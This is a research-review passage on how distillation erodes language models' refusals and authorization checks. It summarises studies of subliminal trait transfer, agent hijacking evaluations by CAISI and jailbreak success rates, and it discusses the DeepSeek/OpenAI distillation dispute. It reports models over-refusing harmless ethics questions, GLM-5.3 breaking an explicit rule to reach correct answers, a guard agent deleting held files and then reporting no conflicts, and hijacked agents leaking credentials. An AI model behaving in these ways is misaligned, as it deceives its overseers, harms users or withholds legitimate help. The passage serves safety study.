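After distillation in chat format, every student complied with more harmful requests on both tests. But students fine-tuned without a teacher complied about as often in four of the six comparisons. The teacher made a clear difference only for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench. Much of the increase therefore comes from fine-tuning a safe model on harmless examples, regardless of who wrote them.

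Earlier research had found that a chat model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activations, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Budathoki and colleagues also computed this direction in the students before and after distillation and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. Plain-text training left the direction almost unchanged, with similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. Training in chat format reduced the similarity to 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. The researchers hypothesize that models learn to associate the chat markers with refusing, and that thousands of harmless examples in the same format weaken the association.

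One suggested fix is to train in plain text and deploy in chat format. However, the student then improves less at following instructions, and that improvement is the usual reason for distilling a chat assistant. Using each format for half of the examples didn't solve the problem, since Gemma still complied with 38.9 percent of the SORRY-Bench requests.

This erosion can occur without a teacher and with a narrow dataset. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters ordinary safety training, and it then complied with 2.6 percent of harmful requests. Training it further with one pass through a set of school mathematics problems raised this rate to 14.2 percent.

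Models distilled for reasoning can lose more. Kini and colleagues report that on HADES, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, instruction-tuned models had a safety score of 80 percent and distilled models 20 percent. But when the prompt contained examples that encouraged disclosure, the distilled models leaked personal data less often, 50 percent of the time compared with 97 percent. They gave stereotyped answers to neutral prompts about twice as often, though their toxicity was hardly higher. They also refused 32 percent of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5 percent for the instruction-tuned models.

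DeepSeek's smallest distilled model may never have had some of the refusals that it seems to have lost. DeepSeek built it on a Qwen model for mathematics, but Kini and colleagues compared it with Qwen's general instruction-tuned model.

Kini and colleagues tried to measure drift directly. They sampled answers from each trained model and calculated how much less probable those answers were under the instruction-tuned model, which gives an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For the smallest distilled model, the result was 27 on neutral ethics questions and 357 on neutral prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. Models with the largest drift tended to have the worst problems, although toxicity barely rose in the distilled models as a group. This may be because, under the formula for drift, a change in the parameters affects refusals only to the extent that it lies along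 the refusal's gradient. A model can therefore change a great deal without becoming more dangerous, or become more dangerous after a small change in the wrong direction.

Counting refusals can also miss some of the damage. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3 8B to decide whether a question about demographic groups calls for recognizing a real difference, such as the frequency of an inherited disease, or for treating everyone alike. A DeepSeek model wrote the explanations that the student imitated. The student's accuracy rose from 39 to 68 percent, but on 435 of 1,624 test prompts (26.8 percent) its explanation was more harmful than before. In most of these cases, the student no longer pointed out a harmful assumption that it had previously flagged.

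The teacher's explanations had such problems on only 2 percent of the prompts, so the student can't have copied most of its problems from the teacher. It had learned to give the right verdict in the right format but had become less reliable at detecting prejudice. Pan and colleagues then trained it further on safer explanations and reduced the 435 cases to 119. They made the training examples from the same test prompts, so the improvement on new prompts could be smaller.

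### Teaching a student to refuse

Adding the missing refusals to the training data does not necessarily make a student safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three instruction-tuned students on its replies. This was true black-box distillation from a commercial model. The teacher was also much safer than Meditron, giving unsafe answers to only 3.1 percent of the test prompts.

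The students nevertheless became less safe. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the teacher's more elaborate replies were the cause. A classifier labeled 57 percent of the replies as simple refusals and 33 percent as borderline, meaning that o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. The researchers then repeated the training on only the simple refusals. The table shows the percentage of 3,150 harmful test prompts that led to unsafe answers.

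| Student | Before training | All teacher replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The small rise for Llama in the second column could be chance, but repeated runs confirmed the rises for Qwen and Gemma. With simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. Gemma still became less safe, but by a smaller amount.

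The borderline replies plausibly taught the students to engage with dangerous subjects but not to judge where to stop, because the students were trained on the teacher's replies without the judgment that produced them. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. That explanation fits the students' mathematics scores, which fell by 5 to 8 points and did not recover when the borderline replies were removed. It fits the safety results less well, because for Llama and Qwen the harm disappeared when those replies were removed.

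In the same experiment, a Llama student was unsafe on either 13.9 or 5.9 percent of the tests, depending on which of the teacher's replies the researchers kept, although the teacher and the collection of prompts were the same. This is the closest these studies come to testing deliberate filtering, since none of them trained one student on a dataset with its refusals and another on the same dataset without them. The result also suggests a motive for filtering, because a distiller who wants a strong reasoner may not accept weaker mathematics in exchange for safer answers.

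Refusals in one language may not carry over to another. In Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data, Qwen produced fewer garbled answers after training but more unsafe ones, while Llama became slightly safer.

Other methods teach refusal more reliably, but they require a kind of access to the teacher that outsiders don't have when it is a commercial model. In their main experiment, Shang and colleagues used SafeLM as the teacher, a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. They trained the student on safety-related prompts through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student's own replies. To test whether the refusals lasted, they then fine-tuned the student on school mathematics. Afterward, it complied with 5.2 percent of harmful requests, compared with 14.2 percent for the model with ordinary safety training.

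The method also worked between model families. After the same mathematics training, a Llama student with 3 billion parameters complied with 11.6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 18.7 percent after ordinary safety training. A student with 8 billion parameters complied with 11.9 percent, compared with 16.7 percent. So refusals can pass from one company's model to another's when the student's developer sets out to teach them.

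In one variant, which is closer to what a copier could do, the student learned from replies that the teacher had written. It complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests at first and 15.5 percent after the mathematics training. Even this variant used the teacher's probabilities. All the students also trained on ordinary safety examples, so the low starting figure isn't due only to the teacher. Still, the increase suggests that a copier who collected refusals could lose them in the next round of training. The better method's advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared when a fifth of the later training data was harmful.

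In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used a modified copy of the student as the teacher, instead of an outside model. They strengthened the copy's internal signal for refusal until it rejected harmless requests as well as harmful ones, then identified the 50 tokens that this change favored most consistently. They trained the student on 100 harmful prompts, moving its probabilities toward the copy's for those 50 tokens only. This restriction protected the student's other abilities.

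Averaged over seven safety tests, the method cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4.6 to 1.5 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 2.9 to 0.9 percent for Qwen3 4B. General ability hardly changed. Two Llama models improved less, with Llama 3 8B going only from 3.8 to 3.5 percent. The method amplifies a signal that the student already has, so it probably can't help a student that never learned to refuse. But a company that distills someone else's model has its own student's weights and could use the method without access to the teacher. A shortage of safety data is therefore a weak justification for a finished product that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

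### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also influence how the student responds to harmful requests when the training data contain none. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. They altered the internal activations of two chat models to weaken their refusals to several degrees, then collected the models' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Each student started as an unaltered copy of its teacher and trained only on those answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful test prompts that drew unsafe answers.

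| Weakening of the teacher | Llama 2 7B teacher | Its student | Qwen 2.5 7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues divide the student's increase by the teacher's to get a transfer ratio. At the strongest setting, the ratio is 31/96, or 0.32, for Llama and 54/88, or 0.61, for Qwen. Llama students kept their refusals until the teacher had lost most of its own, while Qwen students lost theirs gradually. The strongest setting also made 19 percent of the Llama teacher's answers incoherent, which could have damaged its student in other ways. König and colleagues didn't test a random alteration of the same size, so they can't be certain that the students picked up the loss of refusals specifically.

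A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the student starts with parameters θ₀ and that the teacher is the same model with a small change, so its parameters are θ₀ + δ. One small training step on the teacher's answers changes the student's parameters, on average, by:

Δθ ≈ η F δ

Here η is the size of the step, and F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each change in the parameters affects the answers to the training prompts. The product δ · Fδ is never negative, so the step moves the student toward the teacher or leaves the distance unchanged, even if every prompt is about gardening. If δ is a change that weakened refusals, some of it can reach the student. König's teachers had altered activations, not parameters, so the calculation fits that experiment only loosely.

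It also fits the first row of the table. When the teacher is identical to the student, δ is zero, so training doesn't push the student in any direction on average. Those students stayed almost as safe as their teachers. The students in Budathoki's experiment trained on other models' answers and human references, and they lost much more safety.

The calculation applies equally to good and bad traits. In principle, a teacher with stronger refusals could also pass those on through harmless data, but König and colleagues tested only weakened refusals.

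The argument depends on the student and teacher starting from the same parameters. If the student comes from a different pretrained model, δ is no longer a small change they can share, and training on the teacher's answers doesn't move the student in a comparable direction. Prasanna and colleagues found that hidden traits passed through unrelated chat data, but the effect largely disappeared when the student and teacher had different pretrained bases.

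A foreign developer distilling Claude or GPT almost never shares a base model with the teacher, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their leading commercial models. A developer that had those weights would have little reason to distill. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to pass a commercial model's refusals to a foreign developer's model.

This effect may matter more within the copier's own company. Developers often use one version of a model to write training data for the next, built on the same base. If the earlier version has weak refusals, the later one could inherit the weakness from data that look harmless. König and colleagues leave open whether the effect grows over several rounds.

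### From small students to commercial products

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer as students, and most used LoRA. The main exception on size is Prasanna's work, which included students with 70 billion. Commercial models can be far larger, and there is little evidence on whether larger students keep their refusals better. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with three larger students. Unsafe answers rose by 0.9 points in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 2.6 in the smaller Qwen, and by 6.8 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 16.6 in the smaller Gemma. But they rose by 8.4 points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, far more than in the smaller Llama. The larger Gemma and Llama models also belonged to different generations from the smaller ones, so size was not the only difference.

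The experiments also usually end with distillation, but a commercial developer can then add its own safety training, which may restore refusals the student lost or teach it to refuse different things from its teacher. Government tests of released Chinese models therefore measure the combined result of the base model, any distillation and everything the developer did afterward.

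## Does a student keep the teacher's checks on authorization?

A model can usually judge whether to refuse a request from its content, but to check authorization it must also consider who is asking. "Delete the case files" may be routine from a records manager and sabotage from a stranger. A student can therefore learn to recognize dangerous subjects and still follow instructions from people who have no authority to give them.

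### Ranking, approval and declining

A model's authorization behavior has three parts: ranking instructions by their source, seeking approval before consequential acts, and refusing some tasks no matter who orders them, such as unlawful surveillance or using force without a human order.

The ranking of instructions by source is the check that providers most clearly document as trained behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, set out a chain of command in its first version in 2024. The company's rules come before those of a business that builds a product on the model, which come before the user's. Text on a web page or in a tool's output has no authority of its own. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar order. Agents that misapply this order are vulnerable to what CAISI, the US government's Center for AI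 Standards and Innovation, calls agent hijacking, in which attackers plant malicious instructions in data an agent may read, such as emails or websites.

Whether an agent waits for approval depends partly on its training and partly on the software around it. Under Claude's constitution, the model should consider pausing for human confirmation before a destructive action, and a student could imitate that habit. In many products, the harness rather than the model also stops the agent until a person clicks a button.

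Of a provider's safeguards, refusing unauthorized requests depends least on the model itself. A provider can train a model to refuse openly abusive requests, but the text of a request rarely shows whether a court approved a wiretap or a commander approved a strike. For such cases, providers rely on usage policies and contracts, on knowing who the customer is, and on closing accounts that break the rules. A student model can't inherit these measures because they are not part of the teacher model.

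Even a perfect copy of the teacher's ranking of instructions would work differently in the student. The vendor sets the top-level rules for a hosted model, but whoever runs the student sets them for the student. A police bureau could therefore use the copied ranking to make the model obey the bureau's officers and ignore everyone else.

### One order, three systems

Suppose an agent manages a city's traffic-camera records. While sorting its inbox, it reads an email under a duty officer's name with orders to trace one car's movements over the past month and send the results to an outside address. Nothing in the email proves who wrote it.

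A well-trained hosted teacher would treat the email as information, report the request to the person it works for, and wait for approval before proceeding. If it acted on the request without approval, the provider's classifiers might still stop the response, or investigators might later notice the pattern and close the account. Any of these protections can fail, but the attacker has to get past several of them.

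The student learned from transcripts of the teacher's successful tasks, in which emails often contained instructions that the user wanted the agent to carry out. If every instruction came from someone entitled to give it, the rules "obey people who are entitled to give instructions" and "obey any instruction that arrives" give the same answers and have the same training loss. The student's response to the suspicious email then depends on its base model and on the side effects of training.

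Keeping only successful transcripts can make this worse, much as it can filter out refusals. If the teacher pauses to ask for approval and nobody answers, the task remains unfinished, and a filter for finished tasks removes it. Let p be the share of sessions in which the teacher pauses, a the chance that such a session passes the filter, and b the chance for all other sessions. The share of pauses in the training data is then:

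p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

With invented values of 10 percent for p, 5 percent for a and 80 percent for b, pauses fall from one session in ten to about one in 145. A distiller who collected sessions in which a person answered would keep more of those pauses, and the student could learn to ask.

The same student could instead run inside software that requires a signed approval. The camera system would then release nothing until it received a digital signature for this car, these dates and this recipient, made with a key that only certain officers hold. The email may still fool the student into requesting the search, but the search won't run without the signature. The result would be the same with the teacher, because the protection doesn't depend on the model.

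The software is also limited, because it covers only the actions that pass through it and a busy officer may sign without reading. It also enforces the rules of whoever holds the signing keys. If the real police chief orders unlawful surveillance, the signature is valid, and only a model that declines or a vendor that withdraws its service could block the surveillance.

### What CAISI found in released models

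In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Two of its results are often cited together but measure different things.

The jailbreak test measured whether models refused overtly malicious requests. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording prompts to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of these requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

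The hijacking test comes closer to measuring authorization checks, because it shows whether an agent follows planted text as if its user had written it. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials.

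CAISI is a government body with a mandate to compare American models with "adversary" ones, and the announcement opened with the commerce secretary's statement that American AI "dominates". Both are reasons to read its conclusions carefully, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by how the results were presented.

CAISI's later reports on the same companies mostly do not address this question. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, covered capability and political censorship. Alibaba's Qwen appears in that report only as a comparison in the censorship results. The May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covered capability and cost. So the 12-to-1 figure describes models from 2025 and may not hold for DeepSeek's current ones.

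The most informative recent test is of a model from another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), testers put agents in a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each model and situation, they used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none ever hijacked GLM-5.2. They then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones.

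GLM-5.2 did worse on requests whose legitimacy depended on permission. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. Breaking into a system is a legitimate security test if the owner has agreed and usually a crime otherwise, so a careful model might ask for proof of permission. The test counted refusals and blocked responses but not such questions, so the counts don't show whether GLM-5.2 asked.

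A joint assessment by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 also didn't prevent it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. The assessment covered only cyber capabilities and didn't include a hijacking test.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, repeatedly broke an explicit rule when the security company Irregular tested how well it follows instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular forbade it to output code from memory, but the model did so and used that code to reach correct answers. A filter that keeps transcripts with correct answers would have kept these, and a student trained on them would learn to break the rule. Irregular warns that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the violations.

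### Why these results don't identify the cause

None of these tests can show that distillation weakened the checks. Researchers would have to compare a distilled model with an otherwise identical one that was never trained on another company's outputs, whereas CAISI compared finished products that differ in many other ways.

Part of the gap in the GLM-5.2 report comes from the test set-up. CAISI ran the American closed models with their providers' outside safeguards switched on, as the public gets them. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without adding any such safeguards. This fairly represents what each kind of user faces, but it mixes the effect of filters with that of trained behavior. The same problem affects the tests that Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) ran at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, for *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced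 cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked against "safeguarded Claude models".

Open-weight models from other countries have similar weaknesses. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), researchers at the American company Cisco tested eight open-weight models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. They found all eight highly susceptible to manipulation. Attacks that took several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single-prompt attacks.

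Developers also differ in how much safety training they do after any distillation. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking shows that a Chinese open-weight model need not be as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's were in 2025. Outsiders don't know how much either company's models learned from American models' outputs, or whether those outputs included any approval requests. A weak result could therefore come from poor safety training, whether the developer copied heavily or not at all.

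### Teaching the checks on purpose

One experiment measured a form of authorization behavior before and after distillation, and the behavior improved. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that act as guards on a user's device. A larger model in the cloud sends requests, and the guard decides whether to carry out each one, skip it or ask the user.

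The researchers gave each guard a series of ten requests. In one kind of task, the guard had to keep files under a legal hold. In another, it had to withhold refunds above an approval limit unless a manager had approved them. The seventh request was always forbidden. The third was either an ordinary request or a look-alike, which carried the same kind of restriction but came with a notice that someone with authority had lifted it. The guard was supposed to carry out the look-alike request.

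That correct decision made the guards more likely to get the later one wrong. All 13 open-weight models showed the effect, though in some it was tiny. For five of them, the table gives the percentage of sessions without a violation. The last column shows the results of repeating the look-alike test on new cases after distillation.

| Guard model | Ordinary item first | Look-alike first | Look-alike first, after distillation |
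|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning (Nvidia) | 94.5 | 47.1 | 100.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (Zhipu) | 77.6 | 67.2 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Alibaba) | 99.0 | 69.8 | 100.0 |
| granite-4.2-8B (IBM) | 94.8 | 85.9 | 100.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 100.0 | 99.7 | not distilled |

The country of origin explains little here. The most affected guard is American, and the two least affected, Seed-OSS-36B and Qwen3.8-27B, are Chinese.

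To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the record of the guard's actions. When they changed its earlier release of the look-alike to a skip, the guard became more likely to skip the forbidden item too. It was repeating its own decision instead of checking whether the restriction still applied. Most of the models they asked also described the forbidden item as allowed just before releasing it. One guard deleted a file that was still on hold and then reported finding no conflicts with legal holds, so anyone relying on that report would have concluded that the deletion was approved.

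A user can also resend a refused request. If a guard wrongly agrees with probability p each time, the chance of at least one violation in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5 percent, this chance first exceeds one half at the fourteenth attempt. The formula overstates the risk when some items are easier to release than others, so the researchers measured the risk directly. After ten attempts, the most affected guard had released the forbidden item at least once in about three-quarters of the cases. CAISI has likewise advised testers to count hijacking successes over several attempts.

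The remedy was distillation from Qwen3.8-27B. The teacher has open weights, but the students learned from its written replies and not its probabilities, as in black-box distillation. Each of the eleven students had a small set of added parameters trained on 2,808 examples. Training used the standard text loss on only four turns in each conversation: the decisions on the look-alike, the forbidden item and one ordinary item, plus a turn in which the teacher moved on. Every conversation contained both a lifted restriction and one still in force, so a student could not do well by always agreeing or always refusing. After training, all eleven students still released the look-alike at least as often as before.

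The researchers then changed the data and the teacher for three of the students. The table gives the percentage of sessions without a violation after a look-alike.

| Student | No distillation | Full method | No look-alikes in the data | Unreliable teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.3 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 36.5 |
| granite-4.2-8B | 81.8 | 100.0 | 42.1 | 38.5 |

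Without the look-alikes, the two Qwen students improved less, and the IBM model became far less safe than it was at the start. The unreliable teacher was Nemotron, the most affected guard, and its students did worse than untrained models. They learned only from its sequence of actions, but students trained the same way on the good teacher's actions made no violations. The same method can therefore install a check or damage it, depending on whether the data contain the hard case and whether the teacher handles it correctly. The camera agent's transcripts have this problem because nothing in them distinguished an authorized sender from a stranger.

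A developer can thus teach its model to respect approval limits at little cost and without an American vendor. The researchers ran all their experiments on consumer graphics cards. The developer also decides whose approval counts. In an open-weight model, this training is easy to undo. Tian's added parameters can be removed, and a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing.

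On two kinds of task absent from the training data, timesheets and work orders, the remedy worked for most students but failed for two. All the cases were synthetic, and none tested the guard against deliberate deception by the cloud model. The experiment tested whether a guard applied a restriction correctly, which belongs to the approval part of authorization. It didn't test whether the guard could recognize a false claim of authority or would decline unlawful surveillance.

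### The comparison still missing

Tian's experiment appears to be the closest anyone has come to measuring authorization behavior before and after black-box distillation. Tian chose the teacher for its good decisions and built the data to pass them on. A company that copies a commercial model wants coding and reasoning ability instead, and no one seems to have published a test of what happens to authorization in that case.

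A test of whether a student keeps these checks would start with one base model and measure how often it follows planted instructions, how often it asks before an irreversible act, and which orders it refuses no matter who gives them. Researchers would then train one copy on a commercial model's ordinary agent transcripts, a second on the same transcripts with the approval requests removed, and a third on similar tasks completed by people. They would repeat the measurements on each copy with no outside filters. The third copy would help show whether a drop came from fine-tuning on any task data, which accounted for much of the loss of refusals in Budathoki's experiment.

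## Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

The best-known accusation of unauthorized distillation concerns R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI and US officials have since said that DeepSeek built it partly on OpenAI's outputs. The public evidence makes it fairly likely that DeepSeek's staff collected such outputs, but it doesn't show that they trained the original R1 on them. The accusation is more plausible for DeepSeek's later models.

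### The accusations of 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and the model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. Nine days later, OpenAI said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

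Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was investigating with Microsoft, its partner and investor. In late 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly noticed people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. The timing would fit, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 that September.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", but published none of it. Nolan (2025) noted in Fortune that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning trace from users. The answers users could see were also step-by-step, so they might have been enough to help train a rival. But OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without DeepSeek's internal data.

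In April 2025, the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used distillation to copy leading American models. It said that DeepSeek's staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases and paid for them through international banking channels. OpenAI gave the committee more detail than it had given the public, saying that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its models' guardrails to extract reasoning and had used OpenAI models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI also said that R1's reasoning resembled its own models' reasoning in structure and phrasing. The committee published no account records, so its conclusion depends on what American companies told it.

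Later accounts are often firmer than OpenAI's first statement. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, says that OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed in January 2025 that R1 had learned partly from ChatGPT. OpenAI had said only that it was looking into indications of this. In testimony prepared for the select committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack "in early 2025" to create R1. An attack that began in 2025 would have had less than three weeks to contribute to R1 before its release. Mahmood added that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1, but external data need not have come from OpenAI.

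### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

In a memo to the select committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had found accounts associated with DeepSeek employees that reached its models through third-party routers, which hid the source of the requests. OpenAI said the employees had also written code to obtain outputs from American models automatically. It also mentioned networks of unauthorized resellers and said distillation had become more sophisticated despite its attempts to stop it.

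OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, whose models are free to download, and its memo went to a committee that already agreed with the company. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the memo, and that neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately answered requests for comment.

According to Bloomberg, the memo was about how DeepSeek was training its next generation of models, so it adds less to the case about the original R1 than many readers assumed. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", citing that month's disclosures from OpenAI and other companies, including Anthropic's report that DeepSeek had collected outputs from Claude. That may well be true of recent models, but anything DeepSeek's employees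 did after R1 came out can't have contributed to it and is only indirect evidence of what they did before.

### What DeepSeek denied and what it conceded

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

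DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, a model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek says that this text came entirely from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it concedes that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It says it didn't intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining. It also says that the mathematics and code in its web data exposed the base model to many reasoning traces.

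DeepSeek then trained a first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones. V3 and human annotators rewrote these solutions in a more natural style, and DeepSeek used them as the starting examples for R1. After a round of reinforcement learning, the partly trained R1 generated about 600,000 reasoning examples for its own training. DeepSeek added about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, such as writing and factual answers, some of which it had already used to fine-tune V3.

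If this account is accurate, R1 didn't need o1's reasoning. R1-Zero solved 77.9 percent of the AIME 2024 problems and the finished R1 solved 79.8 percent, so the later examples, whatever they contained, added only about two points. They mattered more in competitive programming, where R1-Zero did better than 80.4 percent of human competitors and R1 did better than 96.3 percent.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature's news team that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI examples. But he thought other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. That makes the denial believable, although DeepSeek could still have used OpenAI's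 outputs if doing so was faster.

The denial also covers only reasoning examples that R1 might have imitated. OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models to grade answers and filter data, and grading can improve a model without adding any of the grader's text to its training data. The two companies could therefore both be telling the truth. The denial doesn't cover the 200,000 other examples or rule out that OpenAI's text arrived through a supplier. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a data statement in which DeepSeek says it also licenses proprietary datasets from other companies, and a seller could have used ChatGPT to write part of that data.

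Nobody outside DeepSeek can check whether the company trained on OpenAI's outputs, because it hasn't published its training data. A commentary described in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* criticizes the Nature paper for being opaque on this point.

### What account records could prove

OpenAI's account records are the strongest kind of evidence in this case, because training on ChatGPT answers found on the web leaves no trace on OpenAI's servers. But DeepSeek's open testing of competitors' models is another innocent explanation for at least some of the traffic. Its Nature paper compares R1 with GPT-4o and o1-mini, and two of the benchmarks used GPT-4 Turbo to judge which of two answers was better. Such tests would appear in OpenAI's logs as hard mathematics problems and requests to grade answers. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, so a company there might need indirect access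 even for honest testing. DeepSeek says o1 was difficult to access from mainland China, and it took o1's scores from official reports.

The number of exchanges would help to separate testing from training. DeepSeek tested its own models by sampling 64 answers to each question in AIME and GPQA Diamond and 16 to each in MATH-500. If it treated o1-mini the same way, the number of exchanges would be:

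30 × 64 + 198 × 64 + 500 × 16 = 22,592

Testing several models on twenty benchmarks could take a few hundred thousand exchanges, but millions would be hard to explain as testing. Even a few attempts to make o1 reveal its hidden reasoning would also be hard to explain that way, because no benchmark requires it. OpenAI says it saw such attempts, but it hasn't published how many there were, when they happened or how it linked the accounts to DeepSeek.

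Even complete records would show only that text left OpenAI. To show that DeepSeek trained R1 on it, investigators would need DeepSeek's training files, a witness from DeepSeek, or a mark in the text that survives training, such as a watermark.

### A model that calls itself ChatGPT

Soon after DeepSeek released V3, users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, and many took this as evidence that it had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make this kind of mistake. Most of the researchers work at Chinese institutions, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University. They used an automated jailbreaking tool to press each model about who had made it, and another language model to judge the answers.

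V3 falsely identified itself as another known model in 25 percent of attempts, and R1 in 29 percent. But many of the prompts already named another model or asked for role-play. When the researchers counted only cases where the model introduced the name itself, the rates fell to 7 percent for V3 and 5 percent for R1.

Web data alone can produce such answers. Since late 2022, people have posted large numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, and a model that learns to continue web text also learns that an AI assistant is usually called ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues found the same confusion in base models, which have not been fine-tuned as assistants. The base version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 claimed another identity in 29 percent of attempts, compared with 8 percent for the instruction-tuned version. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the rate was 21 percent in the base version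 and 0.1 percent in the tuned one.

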